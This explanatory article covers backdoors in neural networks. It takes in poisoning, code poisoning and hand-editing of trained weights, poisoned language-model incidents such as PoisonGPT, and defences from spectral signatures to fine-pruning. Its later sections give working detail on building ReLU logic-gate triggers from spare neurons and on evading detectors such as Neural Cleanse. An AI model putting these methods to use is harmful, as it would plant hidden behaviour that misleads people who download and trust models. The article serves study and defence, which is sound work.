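# Backdoors written directly into neural network weights, and the contest with detection and removal

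## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. A network that reads traffic signs might label every ordinary stop sign correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. The person who planted the backdoor knows about the sticker, but the owner tests the network on ordinary photographs and finds nothing wrong.

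In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built this kind of sign reader by tampering with the network's training examples. This is called poisoning, and for some years most research on backdoors assumed that attackers would use it. Then, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed that an attacker can write a backdoor into a network after it has been honestly trained, by changing its weights. Several defences designed for poisoning failed against these backdoors.

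### Neurons, weights and logits

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers that give the brightness of its pixels. The network passes them through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, a whole layer computes

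a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} stands for the outputs of the layer before, w_i for the weights, b_i for the biases and φ for the non-linear function. The output of one neuron for a given input is its activation.

A common choice for φ is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0 give 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 0 and 1 give −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero. So a neuron can output zero for almost every image and a large number for one pattern, as a backdoor requires.

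Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and gives a high activation wherever the picture resembles the pattern in the grid. The final layer has one neuron for each class, and the raw scores of these neurons are called logits. The network picks the class with the highest logit, so anything that pushes one logit far enough above the others determines the answer, whatever else the picture shows.

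Training sets a network's weights and biases. A program repeatedly shows the network labelled examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels), and adjusts the weights and biases slightly to reduce the loss. The result is a file of numbers, with millions in a modest network and billions in a large one. The file doesn't record what any number is for or how it got its value.

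### The definition and its two measurements

Let f be a classifier with weights θ, and let x be an image. The attacker picks a pattern Δ and a mask m, a grid the size of the image that holds 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Each pixel keeps its original value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1. A 4 × 4 trigger on a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit changes 16 of the 784 pixels. The network has a backdoor with target class y_t if f_θ(x') = y_t whatever x shows, while f_θ(x) stays correct for images without the trigger.

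The backdoor stays hidden because the network still classifies ordinary images correctly. Gu and colleagues describe an acceptance test in which the customer holds back some labelled images and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed level. The attacker has to pass this test without having seen those images.

The mask formula describes a patch added to an image, but some backdoors do not fit it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor more generally as a second task that the same network performs instead of its main one when the input has a certain property. That property could be a particular name in a film review, so nobody has to alter the input. The second task can also be something other than returning one fixed label. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a face-counting network so that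 it covertly identified particular people.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attacker must first tamper with the network, which is harder, but can then freely choose the trigger, such as an everyday sticker.

No real backdoor works on every image, so researchers report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. If a network without a backdoor classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and its backdoored version classifies 9,400 correctly, clean accuracy has fallen from 95 to 94 per cent. If researchers then add the trigger to all 10,000 images and the backdoored network assigns 9,800 of them to the target class, the attack success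 rate is 98 per cent.

With ten equally common classes, about 1,000 of those images already belonged to the target class, so a clean network that ignored the trigger would still score around 10 per cent. Unless the tester leaves the target-class images out, the second figure should be compared with that baseline rather than zero.

A backdoor has to be judged on both its success rate and the network's clean accuracy. When Hong and colleagues poisoned a simple network for reading photographed house numbers, one of their triggers succeeded 93 per cent of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 74 per cent, from 81 per cent in an unpoisoned network. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect would have rejected the poisoned network.

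### Planting a backdoor through training

In data poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to copies of some training images, gives the copies a false label, and puts them in the training data. The attacker doesn't have to work out which weights to change. The trigger reliably predicts the false label, so training lowers the loss by making some neurons respond to it.

*BadNets* first tried this on handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel in a corner. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09 per cent of the images that contained it. A training set in which a tenth of the images were poisoned was enough to produce these results.

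The traffic signs were a harder test, because signs appear at different sizes and angles. With stickers the size of a Post-it note as triggers, the networks read between 90 and 94 per cent of stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for the honest network. Those averages flatter the attack somewhat. With one of the three stickers, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, and a buyer who checked class by class might well have noticed. The authors also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the network called it a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

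The researchers found three groups of neurons in the sign network's last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They then tested whether the backdoor would survive transfer learning, in which a user adapts a downloaded network to a new job by retraining part of it. After the American sign network was retrained on clean Swedish signs, the backdoor survived, though weakly. The adapted network classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly and 61.6 per cent of triggered ones. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1 per cent, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent.

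That multiplication was already a direct edit of finished weights, though only to strengthen a backdoor that poisoning had put there. The paper's description of the attacker also allows for someone who sets the network's parameters by hand. According to Hong and colleagues, later work nevertheless used only poisoning.

Poisoning has become cheaper and more refined. In July 2026 the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a downloadable language model write insecure code, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack that hides a backdoor in an image network. In the network as downloaded, the trigger works 0.10 per cent of the time, the same as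 in a clean network. Once the user has adapted the network with prompt learning, which takes little computation, the trigger works close to 99 per cent of the time. The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will adapt the network for. In one case a bad guess left the adapted network almost useless for its intended task, which a user would notice.

In code poisoning, the attacker changes the training code rather than the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the part of a training program that computes the loss. When the victim trains on clean data, the altered code makes copies of the images with the trigger added and includes the network's answers on them in the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished network. Someone reading the code carefully could find the change, but automated tests probably would have missed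 it, because the tests in the popular code libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

### Data, code or finished weights

What an attacker can touch decides where evidence of the attack might lie.

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker can do without | Where traces may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training code and the finished weights | The data set and the weights |
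| Training code | The data and the finished weights | The code and the weights |
| Finished weights | The training data and the training run | The weights alone |

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes much the same distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, using the terms training data control, source code control and model control. It also classes direct changes to a trained model as "model poisoning", which can be confusing because Hong and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks that work through training. Their narrower use is worth keeping because their argument depends on the difference between attacking through training and changing the model directly.

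*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels of access that an attacker on a language model might have: the training data, the weights, small add-on files of weights that people share and merge into a model, and the upload service that lets a company's customers train its model further. The paper notes that most of the literature still assumes an attacker who can reach only the data.

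Hong and colleagues describe three situations in which an attacker could edit the weights of a trained network. In the first, a customer pays a contractor to train a network, and the contractor edits the weights before delivery. The contractor can also have an honest cloud provider do the training, then change the weights before passing the network on to the customer.

In the second case, the attacker downloads a public model, edits it and uploads the result for others to find. This attacker has the network's weights and design but usually not its training data, and uses a few similar images from the internet instead.

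The remaining possibility is an insider, an employee who can overwrite a company's model files. The source for this mentions it in one sentence and gives no actual case. An outsider who breaks in could gain similar access. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) mentions an attacker who copies a victim's running system, studies the copy and then runs code on the original.

The re-uploaded model is the situation with the most evidence. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the most popular collection of pre-trained networks, which then held 39 models, and found 22 entries without a hash, the short fingerprint that lets a user check that a file has arrived unaltered. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected a forgotten update rather than tampering, though tampering would have looked the same.

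The collections are now much larger. The public repository Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models in 2025, and theCUBE Research put the number of public model repositories at 2.96 million by August 2026. Third-party copies are common there. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counted over 180,000 quantized models in January 2026, many of them from people other than the original developer. Quantized models store their weights as less precise numbers so that they can run on smaller machines. This changes the file, so the original's hash can't be used to check it.

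In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, edited a public language model to give a false answer on one specific point while performing as before on other tasks, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. They used the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the model's real developer, according to the AI Incident Database. The model had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor in the strict sense, but an attacker could upload a backdoored model the same way.

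In May 2026, a copycat of an OpenAI model climbed Hugging Face's trending list before the site took it down (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a figure the attackers probably inflated.

That copycat carried ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that malicious code in a model's files is a familiar problem for which scanners exist. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for them to find. A scan of 3.27 million public repositories found only five malicious ones, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com. But the researcher's published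 tool looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions in the files and never runs the network, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights. These incidents show that strangers will download a doctored model, but not how many models with edited weights are in circulation.

Direct editing also defeats any search of the training material. If someone edits a copy of a model and re-uploads it, an investigator could obtain the original developer's clean data and code, inspect all of it, and find nothing, because the tampering happened after training. Training the network again from the same material would produce a network without the backdoor. Hong and colleagues point out that their attacker does not have to do anything to evade filters on the training data or safeguards applied during training. Comparing the model with the original weights, where they exist, would reveal the edit, but a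 customer who has outsourced the training may never have had an unedited copy.

A newer method from Microsoft detects backdoored language models partly by their tendency to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples they were trained on. A model trained on clean data and then edited to add a backdoor has no such examples to repeat.

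## What did the early defences look for?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published several kinds of defence against backdoors, each relying on a trace that a backdoor should leave. The trace might be a batch of odd training images, a small pattern that makes the network put every picture in one class, a single neuron that can determine the answer, or a group of neurons that ordinary pictures never activate. Hong and colleagues, whose handcrafted backdoors later evaded several of these defences, divide them into methods that identify a backdoored network and methods that remove the backdoor. In all the tests below, the networks had acquired their backdoors through training.

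### Odd images in the training data

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) considered a user who trains a network on data from an outside source. The attacker can add poisoned images to the data but never touches the network. Suppose that some of the images labelled "bird" are really planes with one altered pixel. They don't stand out among the raw images, because photographs of birds vary so much. But training strengthens the network's response to the altered pixel, so in the later layers the activations for the poisoned images separate from those for real birds.

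The user first trains a network on the suspect data. For each image x with a given label, the user then records R(x), the list of activations in a late layer, and subtracts the class average R̄. A standard calculation (singular value decomposition) gives the direction v along which these lists vary most. Each image gets an outlier score:

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The user deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The user has to guess in advance the largest number of images likely to be poisoned, then delete one and a half times that many.

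Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the activations in any direction within either group. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off score puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. The condition requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart when a tenth of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ apart when a hundredth is, so it is hardest to meet when the attacker needs only a few images.

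The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small colour training photographs in each of ten classes. In the eight main tests with 500 poisoned images, the triggers worked between 89.8 and 99.9 per cent of the time. The filter left at most seven poisoned images behind, and after retraining, the success rates were within 0.6 percentage points of those for a network trained only on clean images. The filter missed the most images, 57, in a test with 250 poisoned images and a weak backdoor that worked 74.2 per cent of the time. Retraining still reduced that success rate to 2 per cent.

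Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the same separation with a clustering algorithm. They compress the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per image, then have the algorithm divide each class into two groups. It does this whether or not anyone has poisoned the class, so the user still has to judge whether one of the groups is poisoned. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15 per cent poison split 15 to 85. A slower but more reliable check is to train another network without one of the groups and have it classify the images left out. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they already had, but it classifies stop signs that an attacker has labelled as speed limits as stop signs.

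When a tenth of the handwritten-digit data was poisoned, this clustering sorted 99.97 per cent of images correctly into clean and poisoned, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. Chen and colleagues also repaired a digit network by giving the poisoned images their true labels and continuing the training. After 14 passes through the relabelled images, errors on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from about a third to at most 1.6 per cent in any class. Training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

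These filters found nearly all the poison even when a class had a lot of natural variety. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class of "pets", and Chen and colleagues by merging sevens, eights and nines into one class.

These defences need the poisoned data itself. Chen and colleagues state that their attacker cannot manipulate the training process or the final model. The defences also need the poisoned images to produce activations distinct from those of clean images, which doesn't always happen. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures on poisoned images whose activations lay close to those of the target class. Each test involved 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class to search, which no real defender would know, and set the filter to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned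 images, and in its best case it caught almost half.

The method is nevertheless still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to the training data of models that work with program code. Attacks on these models succeeded every time, even when attackers poisoned only 1 per cent of the data.

### The smallest pattern that changes every answer

Someone who downloads a finished network usually has no training data to filter. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that needs only the network and some correctly labelled clean images. The test uses trigger reconstruction, a search for a small change to the input that makes the network assign every image to one class.

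Making a clean network read every handwritten digit as a 7 would require painting over much of each image. If the network has a backdoor with 7 as its target class, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that makes the network read every image as the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while the other classes should need a much larger change.

The search takes each class in turn and treats it as a possible target. For class y_t, an optimisation program looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

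ℓ(y_t, f(x')) + λ|m|, where x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

over a set of clean images x. The loss ℓ shrinks as the network f assigns more of the altered images to y_t. The size |m| is the sum of all the values in the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. An attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones, but here the values can lie anywhere in between, so that the program can adjust them in small steps. It also adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern sends more than 99 per cent of the clean images to y_t.

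The result is one pattern size for each class, and the remaining job is to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. A single extreme value hardly affects it but would inflate a standard deviation. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal curve. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large patterns because they only mean that the class is hard to imitate.

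In an invented network with ten classes, nine need patterns of sizes 57 to 65, one of each size, and the tenth needs a pattern of only 15. The median size is 60.5. The tenth class lies 45.5 away from it and the others between 0.5 and 4.5 away, so the median distance is 2.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives about 3.71. The tenth class has an index of 45.5 / 3.71, or about 12, and the test flags it.

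Now suppose that the tenth class needs a pattern of size 55. The median and the median distance stay the same, but the index falls to 5.5 / 3.71, or about 1.5, and the class passes even though its pattern is still the smallest of the ten. In this network the test would flag a pattern of size 53 but not one of size 54, so an attacker only needs to make the target class look less unusual.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks. They poisoned four themselves: one for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs and two for faces. The other two, also for faces, came from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for all their clean counterparts.

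The test also wrongly flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor in the face network with 1,283 classes. A cut-off of 2 makes false alarms likely in a network with many classes, because about 2.3 per cent of values on a normal curve lie that far below the median, which would be 29 classes out of 1,283. However, the test flagged no classes in the clean version of the same network. Wang and colleagues argue that such mistakes do little harm, because repairing the wrongly flagged classes reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The search was also slow, taking 5.2 hours for that network, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped early on unpromising classes.

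In the poisoned networks, the reconstructed patterns looked roughly like the real triggers and appeared in the same places. For the digits, the trigger covered 16 pixels and the reconstruction had a size of 12. The match was much worse for the Trojan Attack, where a square trigger of size 3,481 yielded a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image. That pattern reliably set off the backdoor but was little help in removing it. When the researchers pruned the 30 per cent of neurons in one layer that responded most to the pattern, its success rate fell to 10.1 per cent, but the real trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time.

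Retraining did better. In a method they call unlearning, Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean training images, added the reconstructed pattern to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the sample for one more pass. For comparison, they fine-tuned each network for one pass on clean images alone. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after unlearning | Attack success before | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on clean images only |
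|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.54, 97.69 | 99.90 | 0.57 | 93.37 |
| German traffic signs | 96.51, 92.91 | 97.40 | 0.14 | 95.69 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.50, 97.90 | 97.20 | 6.70 | 95.10 |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.69, 97.38 | 97.03 | 6.09 | 93.30 |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with square | 70.80, 79.20 | 99.90 | 3.70 | 10.91 |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with watermark | 71.40, 78.80 | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

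Fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoors in the four poisoned networks but nearly or completely disabled the two Trojan Attack backdoors. How well a backdoor survives a removal method evidently depends on how the attacker inserted it, even when every attack used training.

Wang and colleagues also examined when their test fails. On traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, it stopped working once the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, because the reconstructed pattern was then about as large as those for clean classes. On the network trained on 1,283 faces, the test still caught triggers covering 39 per cent of the image, but on the digit network it caught them only up to 18 per cent. It also failed on traffic signs when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors of their own, since small patterns were no longer unusual.

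A backdoor that works only on images from certain classes can also escape detection, unless the defender runs a separate search for every pair of classes. Neural Cleanse therefore works only if there are few target classes and the trigger is small and works on images from every class.

### One neuron that can settle the answer

The search can also return something that isn't a trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, backdoored a network so that a yellow rectangle made it output "airplane". In about 40 per cent of runs, Neural Cleanse returned a shape that looked like a wing. A wing also produces that output, so it satisfies the optimisation without revealing the backdoor.

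ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts with the neurons instead. The scanner runs one clean image per class through the network. For each image, it varies one neuron's activation, holds the rest of that layer at the values the image produced, and records the logits. If some range of activation raises one class's logit far above the others for all the images tried, the scanner flags the neuron as suspicious. The number of steps needed to calculate the full response exactly could grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the scanner samples it, taking extra samples where the response curve bends.

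Many neurons in a clean network also raise the logit for one class in particular, as a neuron that responds to antlers does for "deer". The scanner therefore ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest logit increases. For each of the top ten, it searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron into the suspicious range while changing the other neurons as little as possible. If adding the pattern to other clean images makes the network assign them to the same class, the scanner labels the network backdoored.

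The test covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, many more than the test of Neural Cleanse. In the backdoored networks, the recovered patterns changed the answer on 77 to 100 per cent of images. Most clean networks scored far lower, but the highest score was 80 per cent, from patterns that looked like antlers. The scanner had only one image per class, so each percentage for a ten-class network is based on at most ten images.

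Liu, Lee and colleagues also report that ABS did much better than Neural Cleanse. On triggers covering about 6 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, Neural Cleanse detected between 60 and 73 per cent of the backdoored networks when it had the full training set, and between 7 and 27 per cent when it had one image per class. The figures for ABS are 98 to 100 per cent, but they are average success rates for the recovered patterns rather than shares of networks detected, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The advantage is clearer when the trigger is a photographic filter, because a filter changes the whole image and Neural Cleanse searches for a patch.

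ABS also makes two narrow assumptions. The trigger must work on almost any image, and stimulating one neuron must be enough to raise the target class's score. ABS's developers warn that more advanced attacks might not meet these conditions. A scanner could stimulate groups of neurons together, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

### Classifiers trained to recognise backdoored networks

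A defender can also let a classifier learn the trace from examples instead of specifying it. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train many "shadow" networks on a small clean data set, leaving some clean and poisoning the others with randomly drawn triggers and target classes. They feed each shadow network the same ten inputs and train a classifier to tell from the outputs which networks have backdoors. The training also adjusts the ten inputs to make clean and backdoored networks easier to tell apart. The finished detector needs only a suspect network's outputs, not its weights.

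The detector's average AUC was 97 per cent. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The detector used a clean data set only 2 per cent as large as the suspect networks' training set. The researchers also choose part of the detector at random each time they run it, to make it harder to evade for an attacker who knows how it works. This version scored about 90 per cent against attacks designed to evade it.

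Kolouri, Saha and colleagues built a similar detector in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020). They trained about 2,000 networks for each of four image collections and poisoned half of them. They then tested the detector on networks with triggers that had not been used in its training. The AUC was close to 1 for digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 for German traffic signs and 0.94 for Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs.

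For the digits, even random noise exposed the backdoors, which suggests that some of the test was easy. The poisoned networks had normally trained on one poisoned image for every two clean ones, a ratio of 50 per cent. When Kolouri and colleagues cut the ratio to 1 per cent, detection with random noise fell to almost 60 per cent, while detection with their tuned patterns stayed above 95 per cent.

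These detectors work only if an attacker's network resembles the backdoored "shadow" networks that the defender made for practice. Xu and colleagues say that they make no assumptions about the attacker's strategy, and their detector did generalise to several attacks that it had not trained on. But all their backdoored shadow networks were made by poisoning. One of the unfamiliar attacks was the Trojan Attack, which they describe as changing a trained model's parameters directly. It actually changes them by retraining the model, though it doesn't need the original training data.

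### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

A defender who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can still try to remove one. The obvious method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on clean data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reported in *Fine-Pruning* that fine-tuning took under an hour on a network that would need more than six days to train from scratch.

They also explained why fine-tuning often fails. Training changes a weight according to how much a small adjustment to it would affect the loss. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every clean image, small adjustments to its weights don't affect the loss, so fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change them. A backdoor in such neurons can survive any amount of this fine-tuning.

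Pruning exploits the fact that backdoor neurons are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, least active first, until accuracy falls below a chosen level. The first removals change nothing because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then the backdoor stops working, and further pruning reduces accuracy on clean inputs. When the researchers stopped at a loss of 4 percentage points in accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99 to 0 per cent on a face-recognition network, from 77 to 13 per cent on a network that recognised spoken digits, and from 98 to 35 per cent on a traffic-sign network.

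An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use, and leave idle neurons as decoys for the defender to prune. Liu and colleagues built this adaptive attack themselves. On the face network, pruning disabled the backdoor only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23 per cent, which was too low for the network to be useful.

But the neurons that respond to clean images are the ones fine-tuning changes. Fine-pruning therefore prunes first, to remove a backdoor in neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, and then fine-tunes, to remove a backdoor in neurons that respond to them. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

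| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces, adaptive | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, adaptive | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, adaptive | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised clean accuracy on the traffic signs. The traffic-sign backdoor was harder to remove partly because it counted as successful if a triggered sign got any wrong label, whereas the other backdoors had to produce a particular one.

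These were good results for 2018, but they cover three tasks and one family of networks. When Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on their own traffic-sign network, its accuracy fell quickly. Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that fine-pruning removes a backdoor, because fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose. They could not rule out starting weights from which training on clean images would converge with the backdoor intact. Their definition of the attacker includes someone who sets weights by hand, but they tested only attacks that used poisoning.

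### The premises side by side

Weight editing leaves nothing in the training data for filters to find. The remaining defences examine or alter the finished network, so they could in principle catch an edited one if the edit satisfies the premise in the last column.

| Defence | Stage | Trace sought | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training data, after a first training run | Images with extreme activations along one direction | The defender holds the poisoned data, and the poison stands apart in the network's activations |
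| Activation clustering | Training data, after a first training run | A class whose activations fall into two distinct groups | The defender holds the poisoned data, and the attacker cannot alter the training process or the final weights |
| Neural Cleanse | Finished network | A class that needs an unusually small pattern | The trigger is small and works on images of every class, and few classes are targets |
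| ABS | Finished network | A neuron that raises one class for every image | One neuron is enough to raise the target class, and the trigger works on almost any image |
| Trained classifiers | Finished network, outputs only | Outputs like those of known backdoored networks | The attacker's network resembles the ones that the defender poisoned for practice |
| Fine-tuning | Finished network, removal | None | Training on clean images changes the weights that the backdoor needs |
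| Fine-pruning | Finished network, removal | Neurons that stay quiet on clean images | The backdoor depends on quiet neurons, or on active ones that fine-tuning will change enough to disable it |

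## How can a backdoor be written into weights without training?

An attacker who has a trained network can build a backdoor from its existing neurons. In Hong and colleagues' attack, some neurons respond to the trigger, neurons in later layers combine these responses, and the final connections raise the logit of the target class. The attacker calculates the new weights along this path from measured activations, without training the network on any triggered images.

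### Neurons as logic gates

In the simplest case, the trigger is two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which can each be black (0) or white (1). A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) outputs 0.5 if both pixels are white, and 0 otherwise, so it works as an AND gate. Other weights and biases can make a neuron work as an OR gate or a NOT gate.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | OR: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | NOT x₁: ReLU(1 − x₁) |
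|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose the network gives an image a logit of 2 for the target class and 8 for the correct class. The attacker connects the AND neuron to the target logit with a weight of 20. When both pixels are white, the neuron adds 0.5 × 20 = 10, the target logit rises from 2 to 12, and the network outputs the target class. When either pixel is black, the neuron adds nothing, so the target logit stays at 2 and the network outputs the correct class.

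For two positive weights, the neuron is an AND gate if the bias cancels the larger weight but not the sum of both. It is an OR gate if the bias is zero or negative but too small to cancel even the smaller weight. (The formulas in the appendix to Hong and colleagues' paper appear to have a sign wrong in each case. For AND they give a bias of minus the larger weight plus a small number ε. With weights of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the bias is −0.9, and a single white pixel already produces an output of 0.1, which makes the neuron an OR gate.)

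One gate's output can be another gate's input. Hong and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that responds when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. One neuron computes NOT x₁, and a second computes the AND of that result and x₂. For these inputs, the second neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and for the other three combinations it outputs 0. Combinations of AND, OR and NOT can express any condition on a fixed set of yes-or-no signals, so in principle the attacker can choose any such condition as the trigger.

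Hong and colleagues also cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate practically any function to any desired accuracy. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The gates provide a way to construct some of those weights, at least in an empty network where every neuron is free.

Real images complicate this, because a pixel can have any brightness between 0 and 1. If an ordinary photograph has a brightness of 0.95 at both pixels, the AND neuron outputs 0.4, the target logit rises to 10, and the network misclassifies the photograph. A slightly dim trigger, with brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.8, produces an output of only 0.2 and a target logit of 6, so the backdoor fails. The attacker therefore needs neurons that respond very differently to triggered images and to all others.

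### Neurons that a trained network can spare

Carelessly changing a trained network's weights ruins its accuracy, so Hong and colleagues look for neurons they can reuse. They set each neuron's activation to zero in turn and measure the network's accuracy on about 100 images. If accuracy doesn't fall, the neuron is a candidate.

Researchers who study how networks work use the same procedure, which they call ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) holds one unit at a fixed value and measures how much worse the network performs. (In a convolutional network, a unit is the whole output of one filter.) The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that removing most neurons has little effect on accuracy, and that there is little relationship between how clearly a neuron responds to one class and how much the network depends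 on it.

Hong and colleagues tested this by altering the filters of a convolutional network one at a time. For about 90 per cent of the filters, the network's accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent. Altering many filters together could do more damage, because two filters may do the same job and the network may need one of them. In the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, the attack uses between 3 and 10 per cent of the neurons.

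Overall accuracy can also hide damage to one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some single units matter for particular classes but have little effect on overall accuracy. With ten classes, a sample of 100 images contains only about ten from each. If switching off a neuron causes one image in a hundred to be misclassified, a random sample of 100 will miss the damage 37 per cent of the time. Some neurons that pass this test therefore probably contribute to the network's accuracy.

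The attack can also use neurons that are not silent. Hong and colleagues observe that some neurons respond to things a person would recognise, such as wheels or faces, while others respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns. Later layers give these arbitrary responses little weight, so they rarely affect the answer. A few will happen to be somewhat stronger when the trigger is present, and the attack amplifies those.

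### Separation of activations

To choose among the candidates, Hong and colleagues run the same images through the network with and without the trigger. For each neuron they fit one normal curve to the clean activations and another to the triggered ones, then measure the area that the curves share. They define

separation = 1 − overlap

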